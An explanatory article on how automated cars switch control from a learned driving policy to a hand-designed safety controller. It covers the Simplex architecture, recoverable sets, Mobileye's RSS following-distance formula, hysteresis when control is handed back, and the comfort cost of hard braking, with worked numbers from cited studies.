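# Switching from a learned driving policy to a hand-designed safety controller: abruptness, comfort and predictability

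## Why a learned driving policy is paired with a hand-designed safety controller

Many times a second, the software in an automated car takes in readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), plans a path for the next few seconds, and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. Each pass through these steps is called a control cycle. In many recent cars, the path comes from a learned policy, which is a driving program, usually a neural network, shaped by training data or trial and error. Such programs drive well most of the time, but nobody can list in advance the situations in which they will drive badly. Some manufacturers therefore add a safety controller, a simpler program that engineers design by hand and can analyse before installing it in a car. It takes over when the learned policy's plan looks dangerous or the situation looks unfamiliar.

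When the safety controller takes over at the last moment, it usually brakes hard, which passengers feel and the driver behind has to react to. Correcting the car sooner and more gently avoids the jolt, but the controller then steps in more often, sometimes when nothing was wrong.

### What the learned policy does, and how it fails

A policy is a function that takes the current situation (the state) and returns a command (the action). NVIDIA, which sells chips and software to carmakers, calls the fullest version of such a policy end-to-end driving in its safety report. One model turns sensor data into a trajectory, which is a planned sequence of positions and speeds. The car follows the first fraction of a second of that trajectory before the next control cycle produces a new one.

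Hand-written rules cover the cases their writers anticipated, but traffic keeps producing others. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the robotaxi company moved from many specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, to a few large models. Waymo argues that data should determine what is relevant, in place of "brittle human priors". Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk on Waymo's research, adds that once the architecture is good, performance rises with model size and the amount of data. Rules can't be improved this way, because someone has to write each new one.

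Because the policy is learned from data, its failures are also hard to foresee. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) points out that learned policies typically have no safety guarantee and can behave unsafely in states that never occurred in training. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, who run the driver-assistance company Mobileye, criticise networks trained to predict what a human driver would do next. They argue that this training favours common behaviour over correct behaviour. Most drivers roll slowly through a stop sign, so a network that imitates them well does too. The argument is weaker against a policy that also trains on rewards, as Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says its driver does in simulation. Their other concern, the long tail, still applies to such a policy. If dangerous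 situations come in thousands of kinds, each very rare, fixing any one of them barely lowers the total risk.

Mobileye sells a competing design and Waymo has a long head start to protect, so neither is neutral. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation, while Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further with them. Axios considers the dispute unsettled.

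### The three parts of a safety filter

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, divide a safety filter into a monitor, a safety controller and an intervention rule. The monitor computes a danger score at every control cycle. Often the score is a safety margin, a number saying how far the car is from the states in which the safety controller could no longer prevent a collision. (Other monitors compute how unlike the training data the current input is.) The safety controller supplies an alternative action. The intervention rule determines which action reaches the wheels, and in most published filters it has this form:

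$$
\text{executed action} =
\begin{cases}
a_{\text{policy}} & \text{if } \Delta(s, a_{\text{policy}}) > \Delta_{\min} \\
a_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a_{\text{policy}}$ the action that the learned policy proposes, $a_{\text{safe}}$ the safety controller's alternative, $\Delta$ the safety margin and $\Delta_{\min}$ a threshold. This is a hard switch, in which one controller or the other always has full control. Cao and colleagues remark that researchers have worked mostly on monitors and safety controllers and rather little on the intervention rule.

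Zhou and colleagues give enough detail to follow one control cycle from start to finish. (They place the check inside the safety controller; in the terms used here it is the monitor's work.)

1. The learned policy proposes an action, for instance to hold the present speed.
2. The monitor runs the learned policy forward in a model of the car for a fixed number of steps. If the predicted path avoids every unsafe state, the car carries out the proposed action and the cycle ends.
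3. If the predicted path turns unsafe, the monitor searches for a way out. Supposing that the car carries out the proposed action now, does any sequence of later actions still keep it safe? If one exists, the proposed action goes through anyway.
4. If none exists, the safety controller searches again, this time free to choose the present action as well, and the car carries out what it finds.

Step 3 makes the switch late. A policy heading for a collision keeps control as long as an escape maneuver remains, so by the time the monitor overrides it, the remaining maneuvers may all be violent. If the search in step 4 also fails, a violation is unavoidable according to the model, but the system has some warning and can try something more drastic.

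The safety controller does not drive all the time because, according to Zhou and colleagues, such controllers usually rely on conservative models and perform worse than the learned policy, and their repeated searches can put a heavy load on the car's computer. They also warn that frequent switching between the two can itself cause undesirable behaviour. Their remedy is to retrain the learned policy on the safety controller's interventions so that it needs fewer of them.

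The pattern is older than neural-network driving and comes from Simplex, an architecture that the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. In Simplex, a complex, high-performance controller runs a machine, and a simple, trustworthy one can take over. Sha also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Cao, which criticises last-moment switching mainly because abrupt corrections disturb a policy that is still learning. The physical test in that paper used a pole balanced on a cart, which is quite different from a car in traffic.

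*SafetyNet* (2021) compares a learned planner with and without a fallback layer in simulation. The layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but passive behaviour rose by 29.5% because the car drove more conservatively. The fallback was usually triggered when a planned trajectory left the drivable surface, touched the predicted path of another road user, left an unworkable gap or required impossible steering. The reduction in uncomfortable braking probably came from rejecting bad trajectories before they turned into emergencies.

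### Deceleration, jerk, and two kinds of error

Deceleration is the rate at which speed falls, in metres per second squared. A car that stops from 50 km/h in seven seconds, as in an unhurried stop at a red light, decelerates at about 2 m/s². At 8 m/s², the same car stops in under two seconds and about 12 metres, and the seat belt holds each passenger back with a force of roughly four fifths of their weight. A deceleration of 8 m/s² is close to the limit for an ordinary car. Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, list maximum braking for six models, from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3.

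Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed. A driver who increases braking from zero to 2 m/s² over one second produces a jerk of 2 m/s³. A system that goes from no braking to 8 m/s² in a quarter of a second produces 32 m/s³. People can brace themselves against steady braking, but high jerk leaves them no time to.

Suppose a lorry stands still 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the learned policy proposes to hold its speed. Ignoring steering and brake delay, full braking at 8 m/s² needs only 12 metres, so the search in step 3 keeps finding an escape for another 28 metres, or two seconds. Then the search fails, and only full braking can stop the car in time. If the car had started braking at 40 metres, a steady 2.4 m/s² would have been enough. But the learned policy might have been about to brake by itself, in which case the early correction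 would have achieved nothing.

A false alarm is an unneeded correction of this sort, made when the learned policy would have driven safely. A miss occurs when the safety filter intervenes too late or not at all although the learned policy was about to fail. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) considers the equivalent errors in sensors and ranks misses as the main safety concern. False alarms make the car brake or swerve unnecessarily, which is uncomfortable but causes no crash "so long as other drivers are maintaining safe distances". That condition does not always hold, since many drivers follow too closely.

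Raising the threshold $\Delta_{\min}$ makes the filter intervene sooner, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. Adding sensors does not by itself solve this problem. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports Mobileye's calculation that, in a car with three sensors, braking whenever any one of them triggers it triples the chance of braking unnecessarily.

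### How current cars do it

Waymo's driverless robotaxis generate trajectories with a learned model and pass them to a separate onboard validation layer. Waymo says this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo explained in 2025 that the check is possible partly because the learned model also outputs explicit objects and a description of the road, which trajectories can be tested against. But the validation layer is "AI-based" and draws on reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), so it is only partly a simple, hand-designed guard. In its two posts on the system, Waymo does not say what the threshold for rejecting a trajectory is, how often the layer rejects one, or what the car does instead.

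For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA describes two sets of driving software running in parallel. An end-to-end model does the core driving, and a classical stack adds redundancy and guardrails. In a diagram in the product brief for Halos, its safety system, NVIDIA (2025) shows signals for anomalies and uncertainty, together with safety guardrails, leading to either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". Jensen Huang, the chief executive, described the trigger at the CES technology show in January 2026. As TechInformed's *CES 2026* quotes him, when confidence is low a "policy and safety evaluator" sends the car back to a simpler system. Low confidence can therefore trigger the switch even when no collision is in prospect, a condition absent from Waymo's description. NVIDIA does not explain in these documents how the evaluator measures confidence or what threshold it uses. The CLA is also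 a level 2 car, so a human driver must supervise it throughout and is the last fallback. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) quotes the head of Mercedes-Benz calling it "a very sophisticated level two system".

Mobileye is more open about its trigger. The company combines learned components with formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), whose principles "don't need to be learned", according to Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025). For a car following another, Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* says that the car brakes as soon as the gap falls below a calculated minimum, and continues until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Such rules can be uncomfortable for passengers. In tests for *The Safety Shell* (2023), interventions by an RSS system needed braking at 8 m/s², whereas a design with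 three parallel driving channels needed that much in only one test scenario, and only above 10 m/s (36 km/h).

Mobileye also has a scheme for choosing between plans, called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. A Primary system proposes a plan, a Guardian checks it, and a Fallback supplies an alternative if the Guardian rejects it. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state a theorem that if each of the three fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability on the order of $\epsilon^2$, because a wrong result requires two failures at once. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, that comes to about three in a million. Independence is a strong assumption, since heavy rain can disrupt several sensors at once. The theorem also doesn't address comfort. If the Guardian wrongly rejects a good plan and the Fallback supplies another good plan, this is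 not a failure under the theorem, but the car has changed plans unnecessarily and the passengers may have felt it. Such false alarms can occur with a probability as high as $\epsilon$.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a related design that uses voting. The car switches to a fallback trajectory when its state violates two or more safety constraints, each computed from a different sensor channel. The vote reduces both missed obstacles and emergency stops for nonexistent objects. The mechanism is deliberately simple and takes no account of comfort. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which can drive without constant supervision in limited conditions, uses a somewhat more complicated architecture that is more comfortable and available more of the time.

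### Late and fully, or early and gently

The makers say that a check exists and, in some cases, what triggers it. They say very little about the second or two after the trigger, when the car switches from one plan to another, which is the part that people in and around the car experience.

If the safety controller intervenes late and takes over fully, the learned policy drives for as long as possible, so the car keeps its speed and natural driving style until the intervention threshold. The switch then jolts the passengers, and the driver behind has to react to a car that has suddenly gone from cruising to braking close to its limit.

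Early intervention affects more people but burdens each of them less. Mobileye observes that on a street lined with parked cars, the safest car would creep along in case a child ran out, and it would block everyone behind it. Its passengers would lose time too. A graded intervention, a correction that strengthens as the safety margin shrinks, may require less slowing, but while it is weak the learned policy still supplies most of the command. If the policy's command is bad enough, the correction may be too weak to protect a person in the road, who is then endangered for the sake of a smoother ride. Whether a car should intervene late and fully or early and gently depends on how large each of these harms is, and on how much of one group's safety or time it is fair to sacrifice for another group's comfort.

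## When control switches over and when it switches back

A hard switch can be delayed only while the safety controller can still keep the car safe. To find this limit, engineers compute the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the controller can do so. A state includes all the variables in the model, usually position, speed and heading, so a car 20 metres from a wall may be inside the set at 30 km/h but outside it at 80 km/h.

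*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) builds the definition in two steps. Admissible states are those that break no safety constraint or operating limit. Recoverable states are the admissible ones from which the safety controller can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car one metre from a wall at 50 km/h has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no brake will stop it in time. In the notation of Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the recoverable set $\mathcal{R}$ is the largest set for which

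$$
s \in \mathcal{R} \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, \beta(s)) \in \mathcal{R}, \qquad \mathcal{R} \cap \mathcal{U} = \emptyset .
$$

Here $\beta(s)$ is the safety controller's action in state $s$, $f$ is the model that gives the next state, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains the unsafe states. The paper's simplest example is a small rover whose safety controller only brakes, at $a_{\max}$. From speed $v$, the rover needs a distance of $v^2/(2a_{\max})$ to stop, and its state is recoverable as long as that distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

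The recoverable set depends on the safety controller. A controller that can steer around an obstacle as well as brake has a larger recoverable set than one that only brakes, so the learned policy can keep control for longer.

Under the hard-switch rule, the safety controller takes over if the learned policy's proposed action would take the car out of the recoverable set by the next control cycle. The monitor can check this by simulating one cycle or, if there is uncertainty in the model, by computing every state the car could reach within one cycle. A cruder method that needs less computation is to shrink the set by the furthest the state can move in one cycle and switch whenever the car is outside the smaller set. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving lesson in which an unpredictable student may drive as long as the instructor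 can still step in.

### Drawing the boundary

In the Simplex version, which Cao and colleagues use, the safety margin is

$$
\Delta(s) = 1 - s^{\top} P s .
$$

The vector $s$ lists the deviations from the state that the safety controller steers towards, such as the distance from the lane centre and the heading error. The matrix $P$ weights the squares and products of these deviations, and the weighted terms add up to a single number. That number is 0 at the target state and 1 at the edge of the recoverable set, so the margin falls from 1 at the target to 0 at the edge. The safety controller takes over when the margin drops to the chosen minimum $\Delta_{\min}$.

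Suppose $P$ gives a weight of 1 to each square metre of offset and 25 to each square radian of heading error, with no cross terms. A car half a metre off centre with a heading error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) has a margin of 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. At 0.8 metres off centre with the same heading error, the margin is 0.11. If $\Delta_{\min}$ is 0.25, the learned policy keeps control at 0.5 metres but loses it before the car reaches 0.8 metres.

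Engineers compute $P$ in advance. They take a simplified linear model of the machine and a safety controller of the form $a = Fs$, and search for $F$ and $P$ together. The value of $s^{\top}Ps$ must shrink over time whenever the safety controller is running, and all states in the set, along with the controller's actions in them, must stay within their limits. Engineers choose the solution with the largest set. A quantity that only shrinks in this way is called a Lyapunov function, and it behaves much like the energy of a pendulum slowing to a stop. Since it never grows, a state inside the boundary stays inside.

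While the car is driving, the monitor then needs only a few multiplications. But the boundary is always an ellipse (an ellipsoid in more dimensions), and the true recoverable set rarely has that shape. The calculation therefore leaves out states from which the safety controller would recover, and the switch comes earlier than necessary. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers also have to design the rule again for each use.

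Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried to recover some of those states for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. Starting from a small ellipse, they tested the surrounding states cell by cell and kept those from which the safety controller returns to the ellipse without exceeding the limit. They did this separately for each range of path curvature, so the monitor only has to consider the bends ahead. They also gave the monitor two safety controllers to choose from. In simulation, the learned policy kept control until the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path, compared with 0.41 or 0.39 metres when only one of the safety controllers was available. The advance computation took about 100 minutes for each safety controller.

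Reachability analysis begins without any particular safety controller. It asks what the best possible driving could achieve against the worst disturbances the model allows. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, applied it to a car that has to stay inside a corridor. At any instant the margin $\ell$ is half the corridor's width minus the car's distance from the centre line. The value of a state is then

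$$
V(z) = \max_{\text{controls}} \; \min_{\text{disturbances}} \; \min_{t} \; \ell(z_t) .
$$

Read from right to left, the formula takes the smallest margin along the car's future path, minimizes it over the possible disturbances, and maximizes the result over the possible controls. If $V$ is positive, some way of driving keeps the car in the corridor over the period considered. If $V$ is negative, no way of driving is certain to do so. The boundary is where $V$ equals zero (its zero level set).

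The computation runs backwards over 12 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds. At each step, the value $V$ is the smaller of the present margin and the best value the car can secure one step later. Sahin and colleagues use a car model with eight state variables and approximate $V$ with a neural network, so they do not call the boundary certified. The guard is therefore partly learned, like Waymo's validation layer.

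### The following distance in RSS

Mobileye's RSS draws its boundary with a formula that can be checked by hand. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives the minimum gap between a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$, both travelling in the same direction, as

$$
d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+ .
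$$

- $v_r\rho$ is the distance the rear car covers at its present speed during its response time $\rho$.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2$ is the extra distance if it happens to be accelerating as hard as RSS allows during that time.
- The first fraction is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, at the deceleration $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ that it commits itself to.
- The second fraction is the front car's stopping distance under the hardest braking the model expects of it. This is subtracted, because the front car frees that stretch of road before it stops.
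- The bracket with the plus sign turns a negative result into zero.

For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during a response time of half a second, then commits to braking at 4 m/s² or more. The front car is expected to brake at no more than 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres. If the rear car commits to braking at 8 m/s² instead, the gap falls to 9.7 metres. The choice of $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ therefore largely determines how early and how gently an RSS car brakes, but the formula does not set its value. The 2017 paper leaves such values to discussion with regulators.

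When the gap becomes too short, RSS gives the rear car a response time $\rho$ before it must brake. During that time the car may do anything within the permitted acceleration. It must then brake at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, and once stopped it may not set off while the gap remains too short. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction from one safe moment to the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes the version for cars heading towards each other, which assumes that both behave as badly as possible for the whole response time before either brakes.

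### What waiting is worth

Suppose the learned policy proposes to hold a speed of 15 m/s towards a stopped object. Ignoring steering and all delays, the braking distance is $v^2/(2a)$, which is 14.1 metres for full braking at 8 m/s² and 56.3 metres for gentle braking at 2 m/s². A hard switch that waits until full braking is needed to stop in time therefore acts 42.2 metres, or 2.8 seconds, later than a rule that brakes gently.

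| Deceleration | Braking distance | Time gained over the gentlest rule | Time from braking to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 56.3 m | 0 s | 7.5 s |
| 3 m/s² | 37.5 m | 1.3 s | 5.0 s |
| 4 m/s² | 28.1 m | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |
| 6 m/s² | 18.8 m | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 8 m/s² | 14.1 m | 2.8 s | 1.9 s |

Those 2.8 seconds are useful because, with a control cycle of 50 milliseconds, the car receives 56 more sets of sensor readings. In that time, the object may turn out to be a plastic bag or a reflection, or a stopped car may drive off. The drawback is that when the danger is real, the passengers feel four times the deceleration.

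However, the time gained shrinks as the braking gets harder. Going from 2 to 4 m/s² gains 1.9 seconds, and going from 4 to 8 m/s² gains only another 0.9. A rule that takes over at 28 metres keeps two thirds of the extra evidence with half the deceleration.

### The case for switching late

The argument for waiting until the boundary of the recoverable set rests on two premises. The learned policy drives better than the safety controller, and the safety controller is certain to succeed if it takes over at any point up to that boundary. Taking over sooner therefore gives up better driving without making anyone safer. This conclusion is hard to avoid if both premises are true and the model includes everything that can go wrong.

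Researchers usually assume that the learned policy drives better, an assumption that *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* calls typical. Zhou and colleagues measured the difference in a simulated roundabout with a patch of road that had no grip. The learned policy alone averaged 8.0 m/s and never fell below 5.2 m/s. With the safety controller added, the average fell to 7.1 m/s and the lowest speed to 1.2 m/s, while the variance of the speed rose from 0.79 to 2.1. The interventions made the drive slower and less smooth, but without them the car skidded out of its lane and stayed out.

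They also prove a limit on how much performance interventions can cost. If each step of a trip costs between 0 and 1, and the learned policy is the best possible one for the task, the added cost over $H$ steps is at most

$$
\epsilon_1 H + \epsilon_2 (H-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon_3 H(H-1),
$$

where $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions during the trip. The last term grows with the square of the trip's length, so repeated interventions could be far more expensive than a single one. The limit is very loose, however. With 400 steps and a 1% chance of three interventions, the last term alone is 798, about twice what the whole trip could cost at worst. It works better as a warning about repeated switching than as an estimate.

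Switching to the safety controller earlier does not always lower performance. Cao and colleagues varied the threshold $\Delta_{\min}$ in four simulated tasks, none of them driving. At 0 the hard switch waits for the edge of the recoverable set, and at 1 the safety controller is always in charge. For a pole balanced on a cart, the score rose from 384.5 at a threshold of 0 to 430.5 at 0.75, and fell only at 1, to 304.3. A four-legged robot also did better at every threshold between 0 and 1 than at 0. In a blood-glucose task the score got slightly worse as the threshold rose. For a small drone it fell from 142.9 to around 20, but the spread at 0 was ±297 over five runs, so one good run probably accounts for nearly all of the 142.9. These policies were still learning, and late interventions disturb learning, so the results apply less well to a finished policy in a car on sale.

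A learned policy may be the better driver over a year of ordinary trips, but the hard switch concerns only the last seconds before the boundary, when the learned policy has already let the margin shrink. Sometimes the cause is just dense traffic, but if the policy has failed to see a lorry, for example, its average record is no guide to what it will do next.

The premise that the safety controller is certain to succeed up to the boundary is less reliable, because it describes a model of the car and the real car behaves differently. Jäger and colleagues tested the same switching rule in three settings, making the robot steer the wrong way each time. In a simulation that used exactly the equations behind the recoverable set, looking one control cycle ahead kept the robot within 0.98 metres in all 4,000 runs, just inside the one-metre limit. In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and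 sensor noise, the same rule let it stray by up to 3.3 metres, and on the physical robot by up to 11.4 metres. Looking ten cycles ahead reduced the violations on the physical robot to three. Only a horizon of 15 cycles, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within the limit in every configuration.

Looking further ahead means switching earlier, so earlier switching did make the robot safer here. It need not lead to frequent or long interventions. When a neural network trained on human driving later steered the robot along an urban test track, with a horizon of 12 cycles, the safety controller took over about once per run and for about a second at most, excluding activations at the start and end of the track.

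For cars, the hardest unknown to deal with is grip. Sahin and colleagues simulated a car whose safety filter assumed the wrong friction coefficient for the road, which is about 0.9 on the dry surface they later used. Errors of up to 0.10 did no harm. When the true value was 0.92, an error of 0.20 let the car leave its corridor in 40% of trials if the filter assumed too little grip and in 43% if it assumed too much. On a more slippery road, with a true value of 0.72, the car left the corridor in 73% of trials when the filter assumed 0.20 too much and in 17% when it assumed 0.20 too little. Assuming too little grip didn't prevent failures because commands suited to a slippery road can also take a car with good grip out of the corridor. The car's ordinary controller was deliberately bad in these trials and left the corridor every time without the filter, so the percentages describe a filter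 that was constantly needed.

In the braking example, small errors can cause a collision. If the road allows braking at only 6 m/s² instead of 8, a car that starts braking at 14.1 metres hits the object at 7.5 m/s, half its original speed. If the brakes grip as expected but 0.2 seconds late, it hits at 6.9 m/s. A car that starts braking at 56.3 metres has ample room for either error. The RSS formula allows for delay. With the response time and acceleration used above and committed braking of 8 m/s², it requires 23.8 metres to a stationary object, which moves the switch about two thirds of a second earlier.

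Computing time causes another delay. Zhou and colleagues' safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to solve its search problems, in a simulation that expected a new command every 0.03 seconds. A car at 15 m/s travels almost six metres in 0.39 seconds. Jäger and colleagues' monitor, which looks up sets computed in advance, took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst.

The conclusion that earlier action makes nobody safer also depends on whom the model counts, and models often leave out the traffic behind. RSS does so deliberately, following the common-sense rule that someone who hits you from behind is at fault. The 2017 paper gives the front car no duty to speed up for a fast car approaching from behind, because that duty could contradict the duty to brake for the car ahead, and the monitor could then no longer check each neighbour separately. The paper also shows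 that no car can be absolutely safe, since one boxed in on a motorway has no action that rules out a crash. These are decent reasons for dividing responsibility as RSS does, but a driver who follows 15 metres behind at 15 m/s and needs 1.5 seconds to react will hit a car that suddenly brakes at 8 m/s², and has ample room if it brakes at 2 m/s².

Waiting for more evidence before switching to the safety controller avoids false alarms, but it is free of risk only if the model is exact and the road is otherwise empty. If the model can be wrong, the system has to switch before the computed boundary, and how much earlier has to be found by testing.

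### A safety filter near the limit of grip

Sahin and colleagues also installed their filter in a full-size electric car and drove it around a skidpad, a paved area for testing cars near the limit of grip. A professional driver took the place of the faulty policy and was told to drive out of a corridor 6.8 metres wide. The filter is "context-conditioned", meaning that its neural network takes as inputs the corridor's edges ahead, the assumed friction and the assumed strength of disturbances, so one network can serve many tracks and surfaces.

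At every cycle, the filter checks 129 possible commands, including the driver's, and rejects any that would make $V$ negative or let it fall too quickly. It then applies the remaining command closest to the driver's, a form of graded intervention known as projection. The filter makes a hard switch only if no command passes, in which case a recovery policy takes over completely, with the controls at their extremes.

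The car's centre of gravity stayed in the corridor in every session, at up to 20.8 m/s and with accelerations close to 1 g, though a wheel may have crossed the line. While the car was moving, the filter altered the driver's command 84.1% of the time. It intervened in 99% of cases near the boundary and 15% in the safest tenth, where $V$ was highest. When it intervened near the boundary, it steered in the same direction as the driver in only 12% to 37% of cases.

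The percentages would be far lower for a competent learned policy, since this driver was trying to get out. They are also noisy, and two consecutive drives with the same settings differed by 23 percentage points. The reversals are more informative. The filter always picks the nearest safe command, but near the boundary that command is often on the other side of straight ahead, so even the smallest possible correction is violent. The 15% has a different cause. The filter limits how fast $V$ may fall, so it can reject a command long before the car is in danger.

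### Giving control back

Phan and colleagues report that in the original Simplex design, the safety controller kept control until someone re-enabled the other controller by hand. With this design, every false alarm in a robotaxi would end the trip.

Returning control as soon as the takeover condition no longer holds makes the system switch rapidly between the controllers, which engineers call chattering. In the braking example, suppose that the real brakes achieve 9 m/s² but the model assumes 8. Each 50-millisecond cycle of full braking then leaves the car a few centimetres further inside the recoverable set than the model predicted. After several cycles, this extra margin is large enough for the monitor to accept one more cycle at constant speed. The learned policy regains control and releases the brakes, which uses up the margin, and full braking resumes. This would happen two or three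 times a second until the car had almost stopped.

Jäger and colleagues name noise as another cause. Near the boundary, small fluctuations in the measured state can turn the takeover condition on and off, which makes the commands jerky and wears out the actuators. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sketch of a car weaving through a bend because two controllers are taking turns.

The delivery robot smooths its measurements by estimating the curvature of its path from several nearby points. Using more points reduces false alarms from noise, but the estimate reacts more slowly, so the monitor can miss the start of a sharp bend. Jäger and colleagues used many points on the physical robot and still recorded a takeover that lasted a single cycle, when the navigation software replaced the planned path.

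A more dependable fix is hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold for the return than for the takeover. With the Simplex margin, the safety controller might take over at 0.2 and hand back only at 0.5. Small fluctuations around either value then don't switch control back and forth. ThriftyDAgger, a method for robots that call on a human supervisor, also makes the return harder than the takeover.

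Jäger and colleagues return control once the robot is inside the small ellipse from which their calculation started. They multiply the ellipse's limit by a hysteresis ratio between 0 and 1, and lower ratios make the condition stricter. In simulation, ratios of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 made no systematic difference. The ellipse is already well inside the region where takeover happens, so even a ratio of 1.0 leaves a wide gap between the two thresholds, which helps explain this result.

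Engineers can also set a minimum dwell time, a period during which the safety controller keeps control regardless of the margin. This limits how often control can switch and, in the theory of switched systems, lets the disturbance from one switch die down before the next. The minimum must apply only to the safety controller, because a learned policy with a minimum dwell time could keep driving towards an obstacle after the monitor had signalled danger. Jäger and colleagues reject fixed dwell times as too conservative and argue that a return condition based on the car's state makes them unnecessary.

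Strict return conditions can keep the safety controller in control for a long time. On the tightest circle, with the 15-cycle horizon, one of the robot's two safety controllers took 12.7 seconds on average to bring it back into its ellipse. The other, designed for a lower speed, took 2.8 seconds. A car that drove in its cautious fallback mode for 12 seconds after each alarm would hold up a lot of traffic.

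### The reverse-switching rule of Neural Simplex

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues offers two rules for returning control to the learned policy. Under one, the monitor simulates the learned policy for a number of steps and returns control only if the takeover condition would not arise in that time. Under the other, it returns control when the current state is far enough from every state in which a takeover would occur. Both rules require more than the absence of a takeover condition, so they act as hysteresis.

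The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s², and must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. Under the distance rule, the safety controller takes over at top speed if the rover would otherwise come within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, which allows 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 for clearance and 0.01 for gaps between the sensors. Control returns to the learned policy only at 0.81 metres. The rover takes five control cycles to cover the additional 0.4 metres at top speed, which guarantees that no takeover follows in the next four cycles.

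According to Phan and colleagues, the return rule does not affect safety, because the monitor still checks every action afterwards and can take control again at once. They also found that the exact distance or number of steps made little difference to behaviour. The choice would probably matter more to passengers in a car, where a poor return rule can cause a second bout of hard braking.

The simulation-based rule is the better test because it checks whether the policy, starting from the current state, would soon lead back into danger. In a car, it needs a forecast of what other road users will do over the simulated period. The distance rule needs no forecast, but it can return control to a policy that will head straight back to the obstacle.

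Phan and colleagues deal with that by retraining the neural network. While the safety controller drives, the network keeps proposing actions that the rover doesn't execute, and it receives a large penalty for each one that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set. In 10,000 simulated rover runs, the safety controller had to take over in 456. It drove for 70,974 control cycles, about 16 seconds per affected run, and each cycle served as a training step. Before retraining, the network on its own triggered the takeover condition in 100 of 1,000 test runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it triggered the condition in 8 runs and reached its target in 970.

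An artificial pancreas, whose safety controller switches off the insulin pump, improved even more. Its deliberately undertrained network caused takeovers in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. However, carmakers are unlikely to let each car retrain its own driving network in traffic. Without retraining, control returns to the same policy, which may well fail in the same way if the situation has not changed.

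### The jump in commands at handover

Even a single, well-timed switch can be rough. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) expresses the executed command as a weighted sum of the two controllers' outputs. In classical Simplex, the weights are 1 and 0 until the takeover and 0 and 1 after it, so the command jumps by the difference between the two outputs at that moment. In the braking example, the jump is the full 8 m/s². It occurs again in the other direction when control returns, if the learned policy is still commanding the car to hold its earlier speed or accelerate back to it.

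Part of the jump can come from errors the incoming controller has accumulated before it takes over. Many hand-designed controllers add up past errors, so that a small persistent error gradually produces a stronger correction. If such a controller runs in the background while another one drives, it keeps adding up errors that its own commands cannot reduce. By the time it takes over, the sum may be huge, which makes its first command huge too. The standard remedy, called bumpless transfer, is to reset the sum at handover so that the incoming controller's first command equals the outgoing controller's last. Its commands then move towards the values needed to correct the error.

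Returning control to the learned policy requires similar care. The policy should plan from the car's actual speed, acceleration and steering angle, not from where its last plan would have put the car. If the network keeps an internal memory of recent events, it must keep receiving sensor data while the safety controller drives, as the rover's network does.

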